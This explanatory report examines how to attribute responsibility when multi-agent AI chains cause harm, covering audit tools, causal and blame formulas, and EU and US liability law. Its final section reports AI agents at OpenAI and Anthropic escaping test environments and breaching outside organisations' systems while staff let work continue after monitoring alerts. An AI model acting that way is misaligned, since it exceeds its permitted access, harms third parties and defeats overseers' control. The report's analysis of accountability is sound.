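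The guarantees apply only when the whole system can be rerun exactly, the parties influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. Many companies use models hosted by someone else, which they cannot rerun exactly. For these models, Audita can provide only statistical support. Du and Chen also prove that when honest mistakes are possible, no auditor using only the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and convict everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.

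Each method's error was the difference between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the true ones. On maths problems solved by a team of agents, the error was 0.159 for Audita and 0.589 for a language model judge. The Shapley value, an older way of dividing credit, came fairly close to Audita at 0.223 and did better when the agents ran on the weakest model. In simulated robot accidents based on the patterns in 42 public accident records, Audita made no errors. It also named nobody in 300 accidents that had no culprit, whereas the language model judges named someone every time, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

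The comparison with judges on blameless accidents is the most useful of these results. The perfect score shows only that Audita calculates what it is meant to, because the "true" degrees come from the same theory of responsibility that it applies. It does not show that a court should accept that theory. All the incidents were also simulated. On Who&When, whose logs cannot be rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, about as well as ordinary judges.

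The verdicts also depend heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If the benefits chain's list assigned the birth-date check to the assessment agent, Audita would find that agent in breach. If the list assigned it to the caseworker, the caseworker would be in breach, and if the list left it out, nobody would be in breach of it.

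### What a located step can support

Current tools are accurate enough to be useful for debugging. The experts who annotated logs for In and colleagues needed about half an hour for each long one, so a tool that suggests a few likely steps can save a developer time. Even if the first suggestion is often wrong, the developer can test each one and discard the bad ones.

A recourse claim needs stronger evidence. Suppose the city has compensated the family and wants to recover part of the money from the lookup company. A tool with an agent accuracy of 72% names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, and because that figure is a benchmark average, accuracy on this particular chain may be quite different. The city would do better to use the tool's answer as a lead and then examine the recorded query. If the query contained only a name, and a rerun with the parent's birth date returned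 the right record, that would be much stronger evidence than a judge model's output. It would also point to the retrieval agent and weaken the city's claim.

Some of the tools' mistakes matter more than others in such a dispute. The vendor built all four agents in the benefits chain, so confusing the assessment agent with the drafting agent would not change which company the city should pursue, but confusing the retrieval agent with the lookup tool would. The usual benchmarks score whether a tool identifies the right agent and step, not the right company, so their results don't show how often a tool makes the second kind of mistake. Broader questions, such as whether an agent or a defective task caused a failure, may be easier to answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people reached an agreement of 0.929 on that question, and the best automated judge reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to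 excuse the agent by blaming the task, a bias that would favor the vendor.

An accuracy score cannot support a finding of fault by itself, because fault depends on what someone should have done. Du and Chen describe their verdicts as an input to legal judgment, not a division of liability. Even if every tool identified the assessment agent's failure to compare two dates as the decisive error, the agent could not pay for the flat or explain the omission. The family would still have to show which person or company should be held responsible for that step.

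## Dividing responsibility among several causes

Even if investigators find every error in a chain, someone has to decide how much responsibility each party bears. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed formulas for dividing it. The simplest formulas give the caseworker in the benefits example a surprisingly large share, and correcting that requires judgments that can't be found in the logs.

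### Where the but-for test fails

In the original benefits example, the tool's wrong record, the agent's missed check and the caseworker's approval all pass the but-for test. Now suppose that the retrieval agent queries two lookup tools, run by different companies, and both return the stranger's record. The chain treats a high income from either source as proof of an overpayment, so the family would still have lost its flat if only one tool had been wrong. Neither tool's error is therefore a but-for cause, but the caseworker's approval still is, so the test would assign responsibility to the caseworker and to neither company.

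In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern describes a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started on its own. The arsonist could therefore use the lightning as an excuse.

The legal scholars Hart and Honoré suggested a fix, which Richard Wright developed into the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that event. In the two-tool case, the first tool's error and the approval were together enough to stop the benefit. The approval alone would not have been enough, so the error is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second tool's error is also a cause.

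Halpern objects that the test never defines "enough". In an example based on Wright's own, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea seems enough to kill someone, so Claire's act would count as a cause of a death that David brought about. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set of conditions any more sufficient, because Pamela dies either way. Chains of agents can raise the same problem, for example if the second tool's wrong record arrives after the payment agent has stopped the benefit.

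### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to remove this ambiguity with a definition that works on an explicit model of the events. In plain words, it has five steps:

1. List the relevant events and how each depends on the others.
2. Confirm that the suspected cause and the harm both happened.
3. Look for a change to the other events that would make the harm depend on the suspected cause.
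4. Check that under this change the suspected cause would still produce the harm, even if the steps between them are set back to what they really were.
5. Drop irrelevant details, such as whether the arsonist also sneezed.

If the second tool had been right, the harm would have depended on the first tool's error, so that error is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second tool's error. The fourth step rules out errors that came too late to cause the harm. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, his throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

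Only one throw counts as the cause if the model includes which rock hit the bottle. If the model lists only who threw, both throws count as causes. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model fits the facts. In a chain of agents, the same dependence is a good reason to record when each result arrived and whether a later step used it.

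The choice between definitions of causality often matters less than the choice of model. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) is stricter, and under it many everyday causes count only as parts of causes. The paper offers evidence that a definition is useful, but no proof that any version is the right one.

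### Degrees of responsibility

These tests all give a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for anything that isn't a cause and 1/(k + 1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a given voter's vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes decides the result and has degree 1.

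In the two-tool case, the caseworker's approval has degree 1, because the harm would not have happened without it. Each tool's error has degree 1/2, because the harm would have depended on that error only if the other tool had been right.

Like Audita's degrees, these are not shares, since they add up to six in the 6–5 election. Halpern also calls the formula "naive". One alternative is 1/2<sup>k</sup>, which would reduce each voter's degree in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. There is some experimental evidence that people judge responsibility roughly as Chockler and Halpern propose, though people also seem to consider how many different changes would make someone's act decisive.

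### Shapley shares

To divide compensation, the parties need shares that add up to one. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, can provide them. Add the errors one at a time, in some order, and assign the whole harm to the error that completes it. Then do the same for every possible order and take the average. As a formula, the share of party i among n parties is

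share(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S of the other parties, |S| is the size of the group, and v is 1 if the group's errors are enough to cause the harm and 0 if they are not.

In the original example, the harm needed all three errors, so whichever comes last completes it. Each error is last in two of the six orders, so its share is 1/3. In the two-tool case (leaving aside the agent's missed check for now), the approval completes the harm whenever at least one tool comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders. Each tool completes the harm only when it comes after the approval and before the other tool, which happens in one order.

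| Case | Error | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three errors necessary | Tool's wrong record | 1 | 1/3 |
| | Agent's missed check | 1 | 1/3 |
| | Caseworker's approval | 1 | 1/3 |
| Either tool's error enough, approval necessary | First tool's wrong record | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| | Second tool's wrong record | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| | Caseworker's approval | 1 | 2/3 |

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) defend using the Shapley value to divide blame because it is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame, renaming the parties must not change their shares, and a party that contributes more to the blame of every group must not receive a smaller share. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to lawsuits in which the damage from each act depended on earlier acts,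 and found that the results fitted some existing case law.

The first condition, that the formula always divides the whole blame, is open to challenge. The philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. If some harms are like this, the formula is too precise for them. Someone who only wants to know who behaved badly can accept that conclusion, but a court can't if it has to divide damages among the parties.

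### Why the approver gets the largest share

The two-tool result becomes stranger as more of the companies' tools fail, because the caseworker's share of responsibility grows. With m wrong tools, any one of which would have been enough, the caseworker's Shapley share is m/(m + 1). With nine wrong tools, the caseworker's share is 90% and each tool's is about 1%.

This happens because the formula assigns less responsibility to errors that have substitutes. Either tool's error could have replaced the other's, but nothing could have replaced the approval. The formula measures how indispensable each act was to the harm, but not how much control each party had over it. It therefore leaves out the fact that the caseworker saw a summary without a birth date. Used without correction, it would make the caseworker a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

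The shares also depend on which parties the calculation includes and how it groups them. If one company ran both tools and counted as a single party, it and the caseworker would each bear 1/2. If its tools counted as two parties, the company's total would fall to 1/3, so a company could lower its share by splitting its product in two. If the agent's missed check is added back as a third necessary error, the caseworker and the agent each get 5/12 and each tool gets 1/12.

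*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes a method called average participation, which is less sensitive to who is indispensable. For every group of parties, it calculates how much better the outcome would have been if that group had acted well, then divides that improvement equally among the members who could ever make a difference. In the two-tool case, this gives the caseworker 1/3 and each tool 4/21, or about 19%. The remaining 2/7 is assigned to nobody, because the method drops the requirement that shares add up to the whole. It assigns the caseworker less blame, but the family could not use it to recover its full loss.

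Some people would defend giving the approver the larger share of responsibility. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives a result is responsible for accepting it. An agent that gets a false answer from a tool should reject it, and the end user is ultimately responsible for using the chain at all. The principle makes sense for a company that can compare or change suppliers. It is much less convincing for a caseworker who has one summary and 20 seconds to review it, and Burgess accepts that negligent policies further up could shift the balance.

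### Knowledge, cost and the ability to prevent harm

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility someone should expect given what they know. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

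As Thompson argued, ignorance is not always an excuse, so the calculation can use what a party should have known instead of what it actually believed. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug may sincerely have thought it safe, but a court would ask what a doctor who had read them would have believed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting differently. Nobody blames Bob for failing to save Tom if Bob would have had to die to do it. Their formula compares what someone did with an alternative:

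blameworthiness = reduction in the risk of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the cost excuses. If there are several alternatives, the one with the highest result counts.

The example below uses invented figures to apply it to people who share a name. In this example, each lookup company expected the other's tool to be right nine times out of ten.

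| Party and precaution | Reduction in risk | Extra cost | Blameworthiness if N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either lookup company matches birth dates | 0.90 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Caseworker opens the file, with no warning about namesakes | 0.20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Caseworker opens the file, after a warning and with enough time | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 |

Without a warning, the caseworker is far less blameworthy than either company. Dividing each figure by the total, a shortcut that isn't part of the theory, would give the caseworker about 6% of the blame instead of two-thirds. This fits ordinary judgment much better than the Shapley shares did, but it depends on the numbers someone supplied. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the weight of cost "somewhat subjective", and with N = 100 the caseworker's 0.10 would become 0.18.

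The formula can also assign almost no blame to each member of a group that causes harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who share a lake in which all the fish will die if ten of the fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each can truthfully say that their own restraint would have changed nothing. All of them overfish, and the formula gives each a blameworthiness near zero. The two lookup companies would be in the same position if each knew that the other never compared birth dates.

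Friedenberg and Halpern's solution starts with the group's blame, which depends on how far its members could have lowered the risk by coordinating, and at what cost. They then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among the members. In one of their examples, five members of a committee of seven vote against a bill that everybody thinks should pass. The committee's blameworthiness is 0.390. A member who could have switched sides at a cost of 2,000 has a blameworthiness of 0.073, and one who could have switched at a cost of 500 has a blameworthiness of 0.120.

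This is the most promising of the formulas for a chain, because two companies that could easily have agreed on who compares birth dates can't escape blame by pointing to each other. But it allows each party only one action, while an agent may take dozens. It also requires someone to estimate how hard it would have been to coordinate, which is difficult to do neutrally once there is a victim.

### A decision that most members reject

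In the cases so far, at least one party has made an identifiable error, but a group can also reach a bad decision by combining judgments that were each reasonable. Suppose three agents, each run by a different company, review a benefits case. The orchestrator takes their majority vote on each of two questions and stops the benefit if both answers are yes.

| | Does the record belong to the parent? | Does this income count towards the limit? | Should the benefit stop? |
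|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The orchestrator stops the benefit, although two of the three agents concluded that it should continue. The companies behind those two can point out that their agents rejected this outcome. The first company can reply that its agent weighed misleading evidence as carefully as anyone could expect.

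*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) cites a version of the discursive dilemma by the philosopher Philip Pettit. A firm's three-member committee votes on three issues to decide whether to impose a pay cut to fund safety measures. Each member votes against at least one issue, so all three oppose the cut, but every issue gets a majority and the cut goes ahead. Pettit concludes that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is. Having no responsible individual is known as a responsibility void.

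In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider this conclusion too quick. On their account, a member shares responsibility if they had an acceptable alternative that would have been better at avoiding the outcome. Each committee member could have voted no on every issue, whatever they thought of it. Nobody did, so all three share responsibility for the cut.

The argument assumes that insincere voting is acceptable. That is realistic for politicians, but a company that instructs its agent to report what it finds would hardly want the agent to misreport a birth date to influence the result. Allowing insincere voting also doesn't rule out every void. If a yes on one question can favour or prevent the outcome depending on the answer to another, a member who doesn't know the other votes can't tell which way to vote to avoid that outcome.

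Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees show that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. In the benefits office, one company might be responsible for the wrong record and another for the wrong income rule, with nobody responsible for the lost flat.

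In a chain of agents, though, someone may be responsible even if none of the voters is. A designer chose to have the orchestrator combine answers to separate questions, and could have required a majority for the conclusion too. The designer may have had good reasons for that choice, but can still be asked to give them.

### Holding the group responsible

Pettit and the philosopher Christian List accept that individual responsibility can fall short and argue that the group itself can sometimes be responsible. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the operating company, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

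List thinks only some groups can fill such a gap. The group must be an agent, meaning it represents its surroundings, has goals and can act on them. To be responsible, it must also be able to make and follow moral judgments, have access to the relevant information, and be free to choose. An organised company might meet these conditions, but a crowd would not.

The three-agent vote is a good counterexample to the objection that talk of a group's beliefs is only a metaphor. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that attributing a belief to a group is an indirect way of attributing it to its members, but in the vote the system stops the benefit when most of its members concluded otherwise. This does not show that the system understands right and wrong, which List's conditions also require.

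Individualists object that only people can be responsible, and that any harm beyond what individuals are responsible for is bad luck. List concedes that undesirable gaps in responsibility do not prove them wrong. If pedestrians happen to converge and cause a freak stampede, the harm may be terrible without anyone, including the crowd, being responsible. The case for group responsibility therefore has to rest on what the group can do rather than on the victims' need for someone to blame.

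How far this applies to AI agents depends on the kind of group they form. Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* distinguishes diffuse collectives (roughly, crowds), teleological collectives (groups with a common goal) and agential collectives (groups that can decide as a body). The benefits chain seems to be teleological at most. Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents could form group agents with goals distinct from those of their members. But having goals would not give such a group the capacity for moral judgment.

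In an interview with Franklin and Rachman in *Q&A* (2026), List describes corporate liability as a template for AI systems, but asks how anyone would punish an AI system. A court can take a company's assets, but a chain of agents has none unless someone gives it some. For now, his theory supports holding the city responsible as an organisation much better than holding the chain responsible. The city has officials who can judge right from wrong, access to its own files, the freedom to change its procedures, and a budget.

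### The responsibility tensor

In May 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed combining cause, foresight and social norms in a "responsibility tensor", a table with three dimensions. Each cell contains a number from 0 to 1 for one party, one harm and one kind of responsibility, such as legal, ethical or professional. A weighted sum over the kinds of responsibility gives the party's overall share.

Each party's share of responsibility should be proportional to its causal contribution, which is the probability of the harm as events unfolded minus its probability without that party's relevant decisions. The share is zero if the party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or compensation schemes.

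Most of these inputs are choices or judgments, not measurements.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Risk that a run will fail | Measured: monitors estimated it from partial runs |
| Causal contribution of each party | Defined but not measured; replaying a run could give an estimate |
| Which company answers for which component | Documented by people |
| Whether a party should have foreseen the harm | Judged by people, against what a reasonable party would have known |
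| Kinds of responsibility and their weights | Chosen for each setting |
| Institutions' share | Whatever remains |

Hu and colleagues call causal contribution "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". In their web-browsing tests, they link the developer of the search skill to a badly aimed search and the platform operator to a detour to an outside search engine, but they don't assign either party a numerical share.

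The definition also has the same problem as the but-for test. In the two-tool case, removing one company's error leaves the probability of harm unchanged, so each company's causal contribution is 0. The caseworker's contribution is 1. If the caseworker should have foreseen the mix-up, only the caseworker, of the three, can receive a share of responsibility. If not, the institutions receive all of it. Replacing this measure with a Shapley value would at least give the companies a share. The rules also don't settle how large the institutions' share should be, because they define it as whatever the other shares leave over and fix only the proportions among those other shares.

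Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people with different values will disagree about the weights. They see this as an advantage, because a written weight is easier to dispute than one hidden inside a decision. They want the parties to set the weights before deployment, when nobody yet knows who will have to defend their conduct. That is sensible, but the family would have no part in the negotiation, and the caseworker probably would not either.

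## Who must pay or answer under current AI and liability law

Before a court works out shares of responsibility, the family in the benefits example must choose a defendant and a legal ground. Each ground applies to only some of the five parties and covers only some of the losses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers faulty software but not lost benefits. The family could claim for those under data protection law, mainly against the city.

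### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its product liability rules from 1985. It requires a manufacturer to pay for damage caused by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, so the agent vendor is a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so the model developer might be too. But a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and the vendor chose to leave out the birth-date check.

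The lookup company is a harder case. Information is not a product, so the namesake's record isn't one. But a digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, as with live traffic data in a navigation system, and the lookup tool seems to qualify. The vendor is liable for such a component only if the vendor supplied it, connected it or agreed to its connection. Making the connection technically possible does not count as agreement. If the city's own staff attached the tool, the vendor could deny liability for the tool's defects, but not for its own agent's failure to compare two dates.

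The city only uses the product, so the family cannot sue it under the directive. The city's mistakes don't reduce what the vendor owes the family, because a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when someone else's conduct also contributed to the damage. The vendor could still argue that its product was safe as designed, with a person approving each notice. If a court rejected that argument, the vendor's liability would not be reduced because the caseworker spent only 20 seconds on the approval.

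The main obstacle is that the European Union's directive compensates people only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Lost benefits are pure economic loss, which the directive leaves to other laws. Losing the flat doesn't count either, since the family rented it and nobody damaged it. If the eviction made a parent ill, the claim would include therapy and any earnings lost through the illness, because medically recognised psychological harm is a personal injury. It would still not include the missed benefit payments, because the illness did not cause those.

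### Help with proof, and when it starts

For damage that the directive does cover, it makes a case against a software company much easier to prove:

1. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that a layperson can follow. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them.
2. If the defendant withholds that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
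3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The second step also gives the AI Act's logging duties some force in private lawsuits, because the European Union's directive treats a product that lacks legally required logging as breaking a safety rule. But the disclosure duty applies only to the defendant, so a family suing the vendor could not use it to obtain the city's records.

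Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs how they recover money from each other. No contract can limit what the companies owe the victim. The victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally loses the claim ten years after the product went on sale.

These rules apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. If the city had bought its agents in the summer of 2026, the 1985 rules would apply, and it was uncertain whether software counted as a product under them. An older system can come under the new rules if an update or the system's continued learning substantially modifies it, because the modified version counts as a new product from that moment.

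Member states had until the same day to write the directive into national law, and many were late in preparing. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the following with less than four months to go:

| Stage | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 3 | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
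| First steps | 7 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | 5 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. A delay matters because normally nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

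National versions of the directive will also differ a little. Reed Smith reports that Finland won't let manufacturers argue that science at the time could not have revealed the defect, while Germany mostly will. Finland and Sweden also drafted a less demanding version of the fourth step above, which the directive may not allow.

### Article 82 of the GDPR

Article 82 gives anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR a right to compensation for both financial loss and distress. It applies to controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who handle data on a controller's behalf. If several took part in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, each owes the victim the full amount, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them.

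The city is a controller, and it used a stranger's income as if it were the parent's. The GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, and comparing two birth dates is surely a reasonable step. The city may also have broken Article 22, if the caseworker's approval was too cursory to count as human involvement. To escape liability, the city would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Blaming the caseworker would not be enough, because the Court of Justice held in *GP v juris* (C-741/21) in 2024 that a controller cannot avoid liability simply by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority.

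The claims against the two companies are weaker. The lookup company is the controller of its own database, so it could be liable if it received the parent's birth date and still returned someone else's record. If it received only a name, the family would struggle to show a breach. If the vendor hosts the agents, it is a processor, and it is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or departed from the city's lawful instructions. If it only sold software that runs on the city's computers, it processes no personal data and Article 82 does not apply to it. The vendor may therefore owe the family nothing under the GDPR, even though it could have added the check most easily.

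The family must also prove that the breach caused its losses. The city would probably accept that the breach caused the missing payments but deny that it caused the loss of the flat, which came only after the landlord decided to evict. Still, this is the family's best EU-wide route, because it covers financial losses and lets them recover the full amount from a defendant that can pay.

The stranger could also have a claim, since the city obtained their income data without any reason to look at it. But the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21) in 2023 that a claimant must show actual damage as well as a breach, although the damage need not be serious.

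### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act assigns duties in advance and lets regulators fine those who neglect them, but it gives victims no right to compensation. The vendor, as provider, must design the system to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and document how it does so. Article 26 requires the city, as deployer, to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, choose competent overseers and tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The city must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant. A stranger's income is plainly irrelevant, but the city could argue that it never controlled what the lookup tool returned.

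Under Article 25, a company that supplies a tool, service or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information, technical access and help it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not. Other parties can also become providers under the article. The city would take on the provider's duties if it put its own name on the vendor's system, modified it substantially, or used a general-purpose assistant to assess benefits. The original vendor would then have to cooperate with the city, unless it had clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. In that case, the city could have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to carry them out.

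These duties suit a chain that someone plans in advance. An orchestrator that chooses its tools while it runs may call a service whose owner has never heard of the provider, so nobody has been able to write the agreement that is supposed to settle who checks birth dates. It is also unclear who provides the finished chain when its members change from case to case.

Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, the vendor's failure to meet them cannot help the family prove a defect until December 2027.

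The table sets out what each party could face once all three laws apply.

| Party | Product Liability Directive | GDPR Article 82 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Liable if the model itself is defective | Only if it processes the family's data | Must help the vendor under a written agreement |
| Agent vendor | Liable as manufacturer | At most as a processor | Provider |
| Lookup company | Perhaps liable for the tool, not for the record | Controller of its own database | Must help the vendor if it supplies a tool for the system |
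| City | Not liable as a user | Controller, and the likeliest to owe the full amount | Deployer |
| Caseworker | Not liable | Normally not liable, since the city is the controller | The city must provide training and authority |
| Covers lost benefits? | No | Yes | No right to compensation |

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Any other claim for lost money depends on national law, which varies. French law is fairly open to claims for pure economic loss. German law is generally more restrictive, but public authorities must pay when an official breaches a duty owed to the claimant, so the caseworker's employer would bear the cost. In most countries the family could also get its benefit back by challenging the notice, but this would not return the flat.

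In 2022 the Commission proposed a second EU directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the system did or failed to do. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc recalls in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). The withdrawal hurt people in the family's position most, because the proposal covered fault claims under national law, which can include the financial losses that product liability leaves out.

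### California's AB 316

The United States has no general statute on liability for AI agents. In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

This change is limited because AB 316 only stops a company from arguing that the AI acted alone. It leaves other defences open, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the benefits office were in California, the law would not defeat any of the five parties' main defences, because none of the parties claims that the AI acted alone.

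Agency law, the law on acting for someone else, helps with part of this. An employer answers for what its employees do in the course of their work, so the city would normally answer for the caseworker, subject to the immunities that many American public bodies enjoy. American law has traditionally treated software as an instrument of whoever uses it, so what the payment agent did counts as the city's own act. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, but a company that makes AI can be. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California in 2024 let job applicants pursue a discrimination claim against a software company on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it.

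Negligence law asks whether each party took reasonable care. A well-known American test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent:

a party is negligent if B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the office handles 100,000 cases a year, one in 50,000 involves a harmful mix-up of names, and each mix-up costs a family 10,000 euros. The expected loss is 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 euros a year. If the birth-date check would cost 5,000 euros, leaving it out was negligent. The test suits this kind of omission well, though American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. The family could meet the same obstacle there as under the EU directive.

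California also makes defendants at fault jointly and severally liable for economic losses, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as distress. Suppose the family lost 10,000 euros and a court awarded another 6,000 for distress, with the city 70% at fault and the lookup company 30%. The family could collect the whole 10,000 from the lookup company, but only 1,800 of the 6,000.

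### The agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an Anthropic model attacked three organisations. In each case one company had built and run the agents, so the responsible party was much easier to identify than in the benefits example. The disputes have been about whether any law applies and whether the company can blame its agents.

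Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together what people at OpenAI decided, mostly from the company's own disclosures:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team noticed forbidden internet access but shut nothing down |
| 27 June | After a monitoring alert, staff advised that the test could continue |
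| 5–7 July | After a more serious alert, the company applied partial fixes and resumed the work |
| 10–13 July | The agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
| 20 July | The company confirmed that its own models were involved |
| 23–29 July | It shut down the research models in stages and found the last active one on 29 July |

They argue that words such as "rogue" help the company, because an inquiry into why a model misbehaved can distract from what managers knew and allowed. The article is advocacy, but its timeline supports the point. Twice in the two weeks before the breach, people at OpenAI had a warning and let the work continue. A court could judge those decisions under ordinary negligence law without having to explain why the agents acted as they did.

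OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also linked to an outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and set out planned work on security, monitoring and alignment. Most companies disclose less after a security failure. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that the outside investigation did not assess how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach went or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also supplied most of the evidence that others must use to judge it.

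A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general quickly opened inquiries. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the nonprofit asked for a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages, and alleged that employees or officers had caused the access knowingly or in "willful blindness". The nonprofit argues that OpenAI broke California's laws on computer access and unfair competition, and Bot Mutiny reports that the suit cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

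AB 316 may matter less here than the claim that OpenAI knew. The computer-access law applies to someone who knowingly enters a system or causes the entry without permission. AB 316 bars one defence, but it does not prove that anybody at OpenAI knew. OpenAI may well contest the plaintiff's right to sue, because the plaintiff is an advocacy group whose stated injury is having to divert work and resources to the incident.

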